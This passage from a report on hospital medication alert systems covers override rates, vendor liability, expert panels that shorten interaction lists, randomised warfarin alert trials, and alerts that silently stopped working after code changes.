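A hospital that chose which alerts to delete by override rates alone might start with those about kidney function, which could be a serious mistake. Clinicians were usually right to dismiss duplicate-drug alerts but often wrong to dismiss kidney alerts. One study in the review found only 12% of kidney overrides appropriate, even lower than the range that Poly and colleagues give.

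The 29.4% figure comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014). A kidney specialist, a pharmacist and a general physician wrote the rules by going through a hospital's whole drug list and picking out the drugs that the kidneys clear or that can damage the kidneys. When the hospital group extended the rules to its outpatient practices, it switched off the ones for mild kidney disease to avoid wasting people's time. Prescribers still overrode 78% of 4,120 alerts. Reviewers checked 289 of these overrides and thought 204 were wrong. The usual justification was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, which the reviewers accepted in about a third of cases. The reviewers sampled only prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts in three years, so the result may not hold for other prescribers.

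Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, found that doctors at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate. Four in five alerts were about duplicate drugs. A doctor who wanted to give 9 milligrams of the blood thinner warfarin had to order tablets of several strengths, which could set off several duplicate alerts. About two-thirds of the reasons doctors typed for dismissing alerts were nonsense such as "CCCC".

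Riyadh also offers a rough comparison of authors, which is rare. Clinical pharmacists had tailored seven of the eleven alert types to local practice. Adding up the published counts for each type gives the following:

| | Seven types with local tailoring | Four types without |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 564,543 | 3,882,187 |
| Override rate | 97% | 95% |
| Sampled alerts that fired as their own rules specified | 119 of 159 (75%) | 127 of 148 (86%) |

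The pharmacists' tailoring evidently didn't produce a lower override rate, and the tailored rules misfired more often. The comparison is uneven because the types cover different hazards and dose alerts make up most of the tailored group. Some tailored rules did very well, such as the "stop order" alerts, of which doctors overrode only 21 of 1,116. But a pharmacist who knows the right rule still needs someone to make it work in the software. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010) also found that a hospital's custom alert did no better than the vendor's.

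Appropriateness is a judgement too, and reviewers in different studies seem to judge it differently. Two studies in Poly and colleagues' review covered the same three years, but one found 12% of interaction overrides appropriate and the other found 68%. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but they had worked out shared criteria beforehand, so their agreement doesn't show which study's criteria are right.

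Patient harm is a firmer test, but only five of the 23 studies measured it. Poly and colleagues list all five as showing more adverse drug events due to inappropriate overrides. Three took place in intensive care, where patients are least able to withstand a mistake. For drug allergies, Légat and colleagues found only one study of outcomes, in which overridden alerts seldom led to harm. These results are compatible because an inappropriate override can raise a patient's risk even if most patients are not harmed.

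*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* indicates how often an override needs correcting. Between 2019 and 2021, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 interaction alerts that the system graded "very severe". Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted about four-fifths of these recommendations. If the reviewed cases were typical, around one override a day needed attention. Almost half of the alerts concerned one combination, newer blood-thinning tablets with heparin injections. Doctors often switch patients from one to the other, and the software checked for overlaps across too long a period. Fixing that rule might remove a large share of the alerts.

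### Why vendors leave so much in

Fear of lawsuits also keeps doubtful interactions on the list, while doctors have to deal with the needless warnings. Ross Koppel, who studied medication errors at the University of Pennsylvania, joked to American Medical News that such systems seem to be "written by liability lawyers and not by clinicians".

Ridgely and Greenberg report that lawyers advised vendors that an interaction missing from their lists could become the focus of a legal claim. Fear of such claims also shaped the vendors' contracts. Some barred hospitals from changing the severity grades, and vendors often shifted liability for any modification onto the hospital. Clinicians therefore had little power to remove the warnings they knew from daily experience were useless.

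The law probably does not justify this much caution. Ridgely and Greenberg found almost no court cases on the subject. They argue that a short list adds little to a doctor's legal risk, because a doctor who misses an exotic interaction that the software does not flag would presumably have missed it without the software too. A short list that the profession widely endorsed would probably become part of the standard by which courts judge doctors. A long list, by contrast, creates a record of every warning a doctor ignored. *Clinical decision support systems could be modified* (2011) applies the principles of product liability and similarly concludes that vendors, hospitals and doctors could all use fewer warnings without a high risk of litigation.

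These arguments are sensible, but they are predictions about what courts would do and might not reassure a vendor. Losing one large case could cost it far more than it would gain from giving doctors fewer warnings to click through. Ridgely and Greenberg also had support from the federal health IT office, which had commissioned a shorter list and wanted hospitals to use it, but they doubted that there was a legal "magic bullet". They thought new protection from lawsuits might be unnecessary for software that works well and useless for software that doesn't. The 2011 analysis recommended stronger government regulation and international guidelines on which warnings matter most.

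Liability can't fully explain the long lists, because the research is limited and patient data are missing. Even a vendor that couldn't be sued wouldn't know which patients on itraconazole take the capsules.

### Panels that shorten the list

Clinicians can also choose the alerts themselves. Shah and colleagues (2006) selected a set of alerts for 31 practices in the Boston area and let only the more serious ones interrupt the prescriber. Over six months the system generated 18,115 alerts, of which 5,182 interrupted the prescriber, and clinicians accepted 67% of those interruptions. Many of the overrides also seem reasonable. *Computerized prescribing alerts can be designed to be widely accepted*, a summary of the study, reports that when clinicians overrode an alert, they were often switching a patient from one drug to the other (42%) or had a patient on long-term treatment with the combination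 (21%).

An acceptance rate of 67% is much better than the usual 10% or so, but it covers only the alerts that interrupted. The study also had no earlier alert system for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the selection helped. Poly and colleagues list this study's override rate as 71%, which appears to be a mistake because 71% is the share of alerts that didn't interrupt. The correct rate is 33%, which would lower the bottom of the range in their review from 46%.

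Other groups tried to agree on a list for everyone. Armstrong, Van Bergen and colleagues, in *Identification of serious drug-drug interactions*, describe a panel from 2001 with two physicians, two clinical pharmacists and an expert on interactions. The members rated each interaction from 1 to 10 on criteria such as the quality of the evidence and the risk of death. They then used a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate, see the group's responses and rate again. The final list had 25 interactions, according to *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients*.

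The federal health IT office later paid for a larger effort by the RAND Corporation and Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, published as *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (Phansalkar, Desai and Bell, 2012). The panel considered 31 interactions and kept 15, all between drugs that doctors should never prescribe together. For each interaction, it weighed the grades in existing databases, the consequences, the factors that make harm more likely, and whether doctors had another drug to use instead. One of the 15 is between two kinds of antidepressant, SSRIs and MAO inhibitors, which together can cause a fatal excess of serotonin. Most entries cover whole classes of drugs, and *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* counts 360 pairs of individual drugs in the list.

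The project's panel on how to assess interactions had 15 unpaid members, whom the organisers chose for their expertise in medication software. Six came from academic medical centres, five from commercial vendors, two from organisations that maintain their own lists, and one each from the US drug regulator and a pharmacists' society. Vendors held a third of the seats, so calling this a clinicians' list would be a bit misleading. Their seats gave them influence over the result, but also meant that somebody could point out which criteria no software could apply.

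A companion panel looked for alerts that could safely stop interrupting people. Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues (2013) list 33 such interactions between drug classes in *Drug-drug interactions that should be noninterruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue*. These made up 36% of the interactions displayed at one institution. The researchers had studied 158,794 alerts from a six-month period, as Fierce Healthcare's *Study* reports. If the 36% applies to those alerts, the change would spare doctors about 57,000 interruptions over the same length of time. This projection from old logs assumes that doctors would still read some of the warnings once they no longer had to.

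### How far the lists disagree

Phansalkar and colleagues describe little overlap between the interactions that different commercial databases class as clinically important. Grading scales also differ. The US Veterans Administration calls an interaction "critical" or "significant", whereas First DataBank uses "contraindicated", "severe" and "moderate", and there is no agreed way to translate between them. Opinions also vary among experts within a single hospital, depending on their speciality and role.

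Two reviews of frequent alerts show how much the outcome can depend on the panel. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) describes a multidisciplinary panel that reviewed a medical centre's 201 most common interaction alerts and lowered the severity of 99. At another hospital, experts considered 86 interaction alerts that doctors often overrode and couldn't agree to remove any. Lowering an alert's severity is easier than deleting it, though. A cardiologist who finds a heart-drug warning useless may still want a less experienced colleague to see it, and a panel that needs unanimous consent will keep most of its alerts.

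Agreement is easier among people who do the same job. In *Clinically Relevant Interactions with Anti-Infectives on Intensive Care Units*, seven senior German hospital pharmacists rated 88 interactions. They reached consensus on 52 in the first round and 82 in the second, and judged 65 of them clinically relevant. Some of the increase may come from pharmacists moving towards the group's opinion, which the method encourages. Their agreement also doesn't show that an emergency physician would find the resulting alerts useful.

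Practice also varies between countries. Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues (2018), in *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions*, checked both American lists against record systems in several countries. Most of the high-priority interactions triggered an alert. Only three of the 33 low-priority interactions had active alerts, and only in the American systems, so the other countries had little to gain from the low-priority list.

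Clinicians overrode between 57% and 83% of the high-priority alerts that required a response. An expert panel had picked these combinations because doctors should never use them, but most of the systems made it easy to click past the warning. The rates don't show how many of the overrides were wrong. Even so, a good list evidently isn't enough to make clinicians heed the warnings. U.S. Pharmacist suggested making the 15 interactions hard stops, so that the prescriber would have to read a short text and justify the order in writing.

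By 2013 the vendors hadn't put the 15-item list into their products as intended, which U.S. Pharmacist attributed to fears about liability. The list's small size was also a problem. Hospitals would get relief from alert fatigue only if somebody also removed the alerts for trivial interactions, and the list gave no guidance on the thousands of interactions that are neither deadly nor trivial.

### What a shorter list can miss

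A panel that marks an interaction as safe to silence is predicting that silencing it won't harm patients. A hospital can test that prediction only by tracking what happens to patients afterwards, which is harder than counting alerts. If one in 10,000 of those 57,000 interruptions would have prevented serious harm, silencing them all would hurt about six patients in six months. A hospital would struggle to spot six extra cases among the drug reactions that happen for other reasons. A finding of no increase in harm would therefore be reassuring only if the study was very large or its reviewers traced individual patients who received the silenced combinations.

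Simulated orders avoid part of this difficulty. The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit organisation that rates hospitals, has them enter prescriptions, some of them dangerous, for invented patients and checks which orders prompt a warning. This measures sensitivity directly, without waiting for anyone to get hurt. It tests the rules as the hospital has set them up, so it can catch a dangerous combination that is on the vendor's list but whose warning the hospital has switched off. The test can't show whether a tired doctor would heed the warning. A hospital could also score well by switching on every warning, unless the test counts warnings about harmless orders too.

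Long lists also have gaps. Interaction software looks for drugs that a patient takes together, so it can miss the danger of stopping one of them. Phansalkar and colleagues give the example of clonidine and propranolol, which both lower blood pressure. If a patient on both stops taking clonidine, blood pressure may rise sharply, and the vendors' databases can't provide an alert for that.

An extra alert can also be harmful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, found that almost all studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. In one study, though, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Studies that find a benefit may be more likely to get published.

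Any list needs upkeep, but a customised one needs more because the hospital may have to re-examine its changes each time the vendor sends an update. At the hospital in Seoul, that would mean every month. The effect of the rules can also change when nobody edits them. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) followed 2.7 million alerts at that hospital over 18 months without any significant change to the software. Overrides began to climb after about a year, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. Doctors who received more alerts tended to show a larger increase. In New York, by contrast, Ancker and colleagues found that new reminders kept their effect over time.

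PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, lists a study that found interruptive drug-interaction alerts were less effective after a switch to a commercial record system.

Some hospitals now treat maintaining the list as shared, ongoing work. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* recommends a standing group of prescribers, nurses, pharmacists and others that tracks override rates and edits the alerts. Salem Health, a hospital system in Oregon, has such a committee of prescribers, pharmacists and informatics staff, which meets monthly and uses system data to guide its improvements. In *Epic alerts for ALL high-risk medication combinations begin June 17*, its chief medical information officer, Clarke (2025), told staff that they had been seeing warnings for most of the drug pairs that are unsafe together, and that a new tool would now show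 warnings for all of them. Override rates could not have revealed this gap, because they only cover alerts that appear.

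## Two randomised trials of hospital-designed warnings about warfarin

A randomised trial can show what doctors would have ordered if they had seen a different alert, or none, which a log of dismissed alerts can't. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began two such trials in August 2006, at the same two Philadelphia hospitals. Both tested warnings about warfarin that the researchers had designed for those hospitals.

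Warfarin is an older blood thinner than apixaban and is harder to dose, because the range between too little and too much is narrow. Doctors monitor its effect with a blood test called the INR, which gives a higher value when blood clots more slowly. For most patients, the target is between 2 and 3.

Other drugs can upset this balance. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen damage the stomach lining, hinder clotting and make the body more sensitive to warfarin, as *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin* explains. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, sold as Bactrim, slows the removal of warfarin from the body, so a patient's usual dose can become too high. Metronidazole, another antibiotic, acts in a similar way. *Warfarin Interactions With Antibiotics in the Ambulatory Care Setting* found an INR of 5 or more in 8.6% of outpatients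 who took either antibiotic, compared with 1.2% of a stable control group.

### A box that asks for a reason

The hospitals' commercial software already showed a passive message when someone ordered warfarin together with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,963 nurse practitioners and resident physicians (doctors still in training) to keep that message or to get a custom alert that required them to give a reason for going ahead. According to the trial's registry entry on Syfrah (2009), the researchers expected the forced pause to make clinicians less likely to prescribe the two drugs together.

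A response counted as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had set off the alert. Over about 16 months, clinicians gave the desirable response to 114 of 464 custom alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 vendor alerts (28%). After adjustment, the odds of an undesirable response were 1.22 times as high with the custom alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). Measured against the vendor alert's 28%, that interval corresponds to desirable responses to between about 15% and 35% of custom alerts. The trial makes a large improvement very unlikely, but the custom alert could have been modestly better or a good deal worse.

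The measure also leaves out anyone who learned from the custom alert and stopped ordering the combination, because they would no longer trigger it. The custom group did receive fewer alerts, but that could be due to chance or to differences in the patients they treated.

Given this result, hospitals shouldn't assume that an alert they design will work better than one they bought. Asking doctors for a reason adds a few seconds of work but doesn't force them to think. Doctors in Riyadh typed "CCCC" as their reason.

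### A nearly hard stop

In Philadelphia, the usual safeguard against prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole was a phone call from a pharmacist to the prescriber. Strom thought this interaction was one of the "very, very few" known to matter, according to Penn Medicine, and assumed a more assertive alert would work better. His team built a "nearly hard stop", which blocks the order unless the clinician takes a deliberately inconvenient step to confirm that the patient needs both drugs.

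According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past the warning either by phoning the pharmacist or by recording on the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems.

The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the stop or to the usual call from a pharmacist. This time, a response counted as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the group with the stop and 20 of 148 (14%) in the other group.

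The fourfold difference probably overstates the benefit of the stop. Under the ten-minute measure, an order would still count as a failure if a pharmacist's call persuaded the doctor to cancel it an hour later. The measure would also count it as a success if a doctor met the stop, meant to phone the pharmacist and then forgot.

Something like this seems to have happened. Two patients received the antibiotic late, and two others received warfarin late. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that the antibiotic was necessary and the interruption of warfarin was unintended. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom said clinicians probably got distracted partway through the order and never made the call.

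Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed anyone. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients came to harm, while Strom told HealthExec that the intervention "later caused harm". They may disagree about whether going without a needed drug for days is itself a harm.

The researchers caught the delays because an ethics board had approved the trial on condition that someone monitored patients for harm. The board had first rejected the trial because the stop seemed so sure to work that denying it to the control group would be unethical. Because of the four delays, the trial ended in February 2007, about a month early.

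### When the exception is justified

The stop addressed a real hazard, because warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are dangerous together. But trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is also the best drug for some serious infections. In an editorial on the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston judged that patients who had to wait for it were at greater risk from the delay than from the interaction. Doctors can often manage the interaction by lowering the warfarin dose and checking the INR more often. Even when pharmacists phoned about every such order, roughly 300 patients a year received both drugs at the Philadelphia hospitals, and Strom accepted that this was sometimes warranted.

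The designers had foreseen one exception, preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, which clinicians could claim on the screen. A doctor treating an infection that the patient already had needed to phone, which was slower even though the need was more urgent.

The stop also blocked the order without passing it to anyone. If the doctor forgot to call, no pharmacist knew that a patient was waiting. Putting each blocked order on a pharmacist's list would have avoided relying on a busy resident's memory. Strom suggested making the process a bit less complicated.

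Under the rule from the opening section, a more forceful alert needs a higher chance of harm to justify it, because its false alarms are worse. Suppose that harm from the interaction is 20 times as bad as reading a needless message. A message is then worth showing whenever the chance of harm is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the alert instead holds up a treatment, and the delay is half as bad as the harm from the interaction, the threshold rises to 10/30, or about 33%. The same medical knowledge can therefore justify showing a warning but not stopping the treatment.

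The stop may have prevented roughly 85 orders, since 111 of the 194 alerts had the desired response and only 26 would have at the control group's success rate. If each order involved a different patient, and the outpatient figures apply, about six fewer patients would have reached an INR of 5 or more. Most people with a high INR don't bleed, and pharmacists' calls might have prevented some of those orders without the stop. The stop therefore probably prevented few bleeds, and the four delays were a substantial drawback by comparison.

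Hard stops may still be useful elsewhere, and they make most sense where almost no patient could be an exception. Strom's example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit organisation, argues for hard stops on maximum doses in PSQH's *ISMP*. An order for ten times the usual dose is more likely to be a typing error than a considered decision.

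A systematic review of hard stops, which TechTarget reported on, also concluded that they have an important role. The review said hospitals should assess possible harms carefully and involve users throughout the design. In one of the reviewed studies, clinicians accepted the hard stops well, probably because there were few.

Reviews that count successful alerts can hide problems like the one in Philadelphia. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* correctly lists the nearly hard stop among the trials that improved prescribing, but the trial's researchers had to switch it off. In the same review, 50 of 56 non-randomised studies reported better prescribing, compared with 8 of 13 randomised trials, so weaker study designs may make alerts look more effective than they are. Even among the randomised trials, only two clearly concealed which group the next participant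 would join.

### Author, wording and force

The two Philadelphia trials look like tests of whether hospitals design better alerts than vendors, but each compared several things at once.

| | Painkiller trial | Antibiotic trial |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's alert | Asks for a reason, then lets the order through | Blocks the order, with two ways past |
| Comparison | Vendor's passive message | Phone call from a pharmacist |
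| Desirable responses to the hospital's alert | 25% | 57% |
| Desirable responses in the comparison group | 28% | 14% |

In the painkiller trial, the alerts differed in who designed them, how they looked and whether users had to respond. Suppose the hospital's wording raised the success rate by five points, but having to respond annoyed people and lowered it by eight. The result would be the three-point deficit that Strom and colleagues found, and nobody could tell from it that the wording had helped.

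Separating these effects would take at least four groups, to test the hospital's wording and the vendor's, each with and without a compulsory response. Even that would test only how the message is written. Both alerts in the painkiller trial warned about the same drugs, so the trial did not test whether a hospital or a vendor is better at choosing which hazards deserve a warning.

The antibiotic trial didn't include a vendor's alert. But both of the hospital's alerts came from the same research group and ran in the same hospitals during the same months, and the one that blocked orders did far better than the one that prompted doctors for a reason. This suggests an alert's forcefulness matters a lot, although the drugs also differed, and doctors may find a painkiller easier to justify than an antibiotic.

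Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, provide better evidence on this from Brigham and Women's Hospital. Over two decades, the hospital's pharmacists and physicians had developed a short list of interactions for its own record system. In May 2015 the hospital moved to Epic, a commercial system, and adopted First DataBank's list of interactions with few changes. Interaction alerts that interrupted the prescriber rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders in the outpatient clinics, and the share clinicians accepted fell from 31% to 6%.

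Acceptance also fell for identical pairs of drugs, from 32% to 18% for warfarin with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and from 30% to 9% for the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole. The clinicians' choice of hazards can't explain these drops, so it can't be the only reason for the earlier success.

The alerts had also changed in other ways. The old system warned doctors as soon as they chose a drug, made them answer each alert separately and blocked the most dangerous drug pairs outright. The new system showed the alerts together when the doctor was about to sign the orders, and the doctor could dismiss them all with one click.

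The number of alerts seems to have been a smaller factor. In March 2016 the hospital hid the least severe ones, which halved the total, but acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. An earlier change to the old system had made much more difference. That system originally interrupted doctors in the same way for every interaction. When the hospital introduced hard stops for the worst drug pairs and passive notes for the mildest, acceptance of the alerts in the middle rose from 10% to 29%. The hospital was responsible for the alerts both before and after that change, so a change of author can't explain the improvement.

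Wright and colleagues therefore mainly blame the design of the new alerts, especially the loss of clear differences between severity levels. Their study compares one period with another at a single hospital, and they didn't check whether clinicians were right to accept or dismiss an alert. They want a randomised trial that varies the features separately.

Boston's old system put warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in the middle group, where a doctor could proceed after giving a reason. The Philadelphia team made the same pair a nearly hard stop. Both hospitals recognised the hazard but disagreed about how strict the rule should be, so leaving the rule to domain experts doesn't settle that.

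### Newer trials

*System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a randomised pilot in a large health system, tested locally designed alerts for apixaban and a similar drug in 2022 and 2023. It didn't compare them with a vendor's alerts, but it shows that local alerts can go wrong even when developers use a careful process built around prescribers' needs. Incomplete data caused 16 false alerts out of 243, and two scenarios had errors in their design or execution, which the team found and fixed quickly.

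A Dutch trial in nine intensive care units comes closer to testing the effect of who writes the rules. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) describe the plan in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. A national group of pharmacists wrote the standard Dutch list of interactions, which originated outside hospitals. A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists reviewed common interactions on that list and decided which ones mattered in intensive care, where staff watch patients closely enough to make some combinations acceptable. The software then silenced the alerts the panel had rejected. The units switched to the new version one at a time, in random order.

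Among 9,887 patients, the new alerts reduced high-risk combinations by 12% after adjustment (confidence interval 5% to 18%). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) also reports that monitoring improved when doctors couldn't avoid a risky combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

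In five of the nine units, the same software displayed the alerts before and after, so the main change was which hazards it warned about. This is decent evidence that specialists can improve a general list by cutting it down for their own patients. But both lists came from domain experts, so this doesn't compare clinicians with engineers. The other four units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so part of the 12% may come from having any alerts at all. Every unit also received training and two reports comparing its prescribing with that of the other units, and these alone could have changed doctors' habits. The results also relied on the panel's judgement of which combinations were high-risk, so the 12% shows that doctors followed the panel's list more closely. The shorter stays are better evidence that the list was right.

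## Alerts at a Boston hospital that stopped working unnoticed

Alerts work only while the software can recognise the drugs and tests they refer to, however well a panel chooses its list of hazards. In November 2009, Brigham and Women's Hospital changed its record system's internal code for amiodarone, a heart drug, from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated a safety reminder that looked for code 40, and the hospital discovered the problem by accident in February 2013.

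Brigham was better placed than most hospitals to avoid this failure because it had its own record system and knowledge engineers to look after the rules. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated this failure and three others there in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. They had full access to the source code, the logs and the people who ran the system.

### How the amiodarone reminder faded

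Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms, but it often makes the thyroid underactive and sometimes makes it overactive. The hospital therefore wanted patients on the drug to have a TSH test every year. The reminder fired if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no TSH result from the past year. That was sensible medicine, and the rule itself never changed. This is what happened after the drug's code did:

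1. Patients already on amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so the reminder still fired for them.
2. New patients got code 7099, which the rule didn't recognise. But no reminder was due until they had taken the drug for a year, so at first nothing looked different.
3. From late 2010, the reminder missed new patients who had passed the one-year mark. Meanwhile, some of the older patients came off the drug, and the number of reminders slowly fell.
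4. In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the system when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day, and the number of reminders jumped.

To estimate how many reminders were missed, Wright and colleagues fitted a model to the periods when the reminder worked, allowing for weekends and the general growth in alerts. They estimated that it should have fired 33,293 times during the failure. It fired 23,519 times, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. The number of patients affected is smaller, because the reminder can fire repeatedly for the same person. The study didn't measure whether any patients were harmed.

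Doctors were still getting about 70% of the reminders, which probably made the fault harder to notice than a complete failure.

### Three more failures

Massachusetts requires regular lead tests for young children. Brigham's system suggested one for any child aged 23 to 29 months with no result from the previous six months. In 2009 this reminder stopped, while those for children aged one, three and four continued. Someone had added conditions for sex and smoking status to the rule without specifying which values should count. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. Wright and colleagues suspect that a knowledge engineer meant to edit a different rule, in which case any testing would have focused on that one.

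The team spotted the gap by graphing how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. To find the cause, they had to restore old backup tapes, because the engineers' change log had no entry for this rule since 2006 and a fault in the automatic log had muddled the order of edits. The reminder had been working again since 2011 because somebody had removed the two conditions, also without recording the change.

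The other two failures produced too many alerts. In one, a software upgrade tidied the code that processes reminders, which wasn't supposed to change what they did. Reminders began firing for the wrong patients, often several times. For example, the system suggested a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy.

The last case involved antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, which make clots less likely. A reminder suggested one for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't taking any. The rule relied on a separate classification service to identify these drugs. After a server restart, that service began reporting that no drug was an antiplatelet, so the reminder also appeared for patients already on aspirin.

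| Reminder | What changed | Duration | Estimated error | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for amiodarone | The drug's internal code | Over 3 years | 9,774 too few | A demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | An accidental edit | 850 days | 176,708 too few | Graphs of past firing |
| All reminders | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 too many | User reports |
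| Antiplatelet drugs | A separate service failed | 19 days | 69,592 too many | User reports |

Failures that stopped alerts from appearing lasted years, while those that produced false alerts lasted only days or weeks. A missing alert gives doctors nothing to complain about, as with the laboratory comments in Sydney. Doctors who relied on the thyroid reminder may even have taken its absence to mean that the test was up to date.

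### The curly braces problem

A rule like the amiodarone reminder has a clinical part, which a physician can read and judge, and a part that ties it to the hospital's own data. Arden Syntax, an open standard for writing medical rules, makes the division easy to see. As *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval* explains, each rule is a separate module with slots for its data, the event that starts it, its logic and its action. In simplified form, the amiodarone rule might look like this:

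```
data:    drug_start := { first order with drug code 40 }
         last_tsh   := { latest result with test code TSH }
logic:   drug_start is at least a year ago, and
         last_tsh is missing or over a year old
action:  suggest a TSH test
```

The standard covers what is outside the curly braces. Each hospital has to write what goes inside them, because that depends on how it stores its records. Training slides from Medexter, a company that works with Arden Syntax, show braces around a database query for a client's medication, dosage and status. The query will only run on a database that has the table and column names it uses.

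Programmers call this the curly braces problem. If Brigham gives the rule to a hospital that stores amiodarone under code 5512, the logic is still right but the rule matches no patients. Someone at the second hospital who knows its database well enough has to rewrite the braces. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* describes a collection of 2,300 medication rules that would probably be useful elsewhere, but that other systems could get only by manual copying. Most of the rules in that study used local dictionaries.

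An upgrade can cause the same trouble even if the rule isn't moved, because it changes the database the rule was written for. Systems that don't depend on codes have a similar problem. A learned model's performance can drift as patients change, and a new language model may interpret an old instruction differently.

A broken link can silence an alert or make it fire too often, depending on what the rule checks for. The amiodarone rule fires when it finds the drug in a patient's record but no recent test, so losing the drug's code silenced it. If the laboratory renames the test, the rule will find no results and fire for everyone on the drug. This happened with a similar alert at one hospital when its laboratory changed the test's code from "TSH" to "TSH3".

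The rule "Stop if the record shows poor kidney function" silently stops working when a code changes. If the rule is instead "Stop unless the record shows a recent, normal kidney test", the same change makes the system stop too often, and somebody will complain within days. However, this version also makes the system stop for every patient whose test is merely missing, so it causes more false alarms even when nothing is broken.

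### How often rules break

Brigham's experience seems typical. Wright and colleagues surveyed a mailing list of hospital informatics chiefs, the physicians in charge of clinical software, and got 29 replies. All but two had seen alerts malfunction, and 11 reported at least four malfunctions a year. Respondents could choose several causes, and 18 blamed software upgrades while 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 of the hospitals, but routine testing had found any at only nine. No one was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

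Chiefs who had seen alerts fail were probably more likely to reply, so the true rates may be lower. On the other hand, the chiefs could report only failures that somebody had noticed.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for unnoticed alert malfunctions at an Oregon hospital that used Epic. They reviewed five years of firing data for 226 alerts and confirmed four malfunctions, none of which staff or users had spotted. Nine other odd patterns remained unexplained. One of the four alerts was meant to direct doctors who ordered enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, to a standard set of orders. It relied on a dummy entry in the pharmacy's drug list. When routine maintenance replaced that entry with the real drug, the alert went from firing at least 60 times a month to fewer than 10. Another alert,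 about flu vaccination, did not fire for two winters because nobody had switched it back on.

The largest collection comes from Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, who gathered 68 cases from 14 American sites through interviews, surveys and alert logs, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sound design, but a mistake in building the rule | 14 |
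| Mistake in the design itself | 11 |
| New code or term that nobody added to the rule | 10 |
| Defect in the record software | 10 |
| Error in moving rules between computer systems, such as from test to live | 7 |
| Change in the values or units of the data | 6 |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 |
| Alert text that didn't match the rule's logic | 3 |
| Rule wrongly switched on or off | 2 |
| Edit to a component that other rules shared | 1 |

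Thirty-seven of the rules, just over half, had never worked properly. In 33 cases the alert fired when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should. The real share of silent failures is probably higher, because 37 of the cases were reported by users, who mostly report what they can see. At one hospital, a service that advises on scans stopped sending results for four days, and nobody complained about the loss of an alert that normally fired more than 1,000 times a day.

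Small details in the data can cause a lot of trouble. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures that all involved how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or as a spray. Some caused false alarms and others missed hazards. Hospitals seldom publish their failures. *A scoping review of rule-based clinical decision support malfunctions* (2024) found only 28 articles, covering 130 malfunctions. The 11 informatics chiefs with at least four malfunctions a year would together see that many in about three years.

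### Which part of the authorship failed

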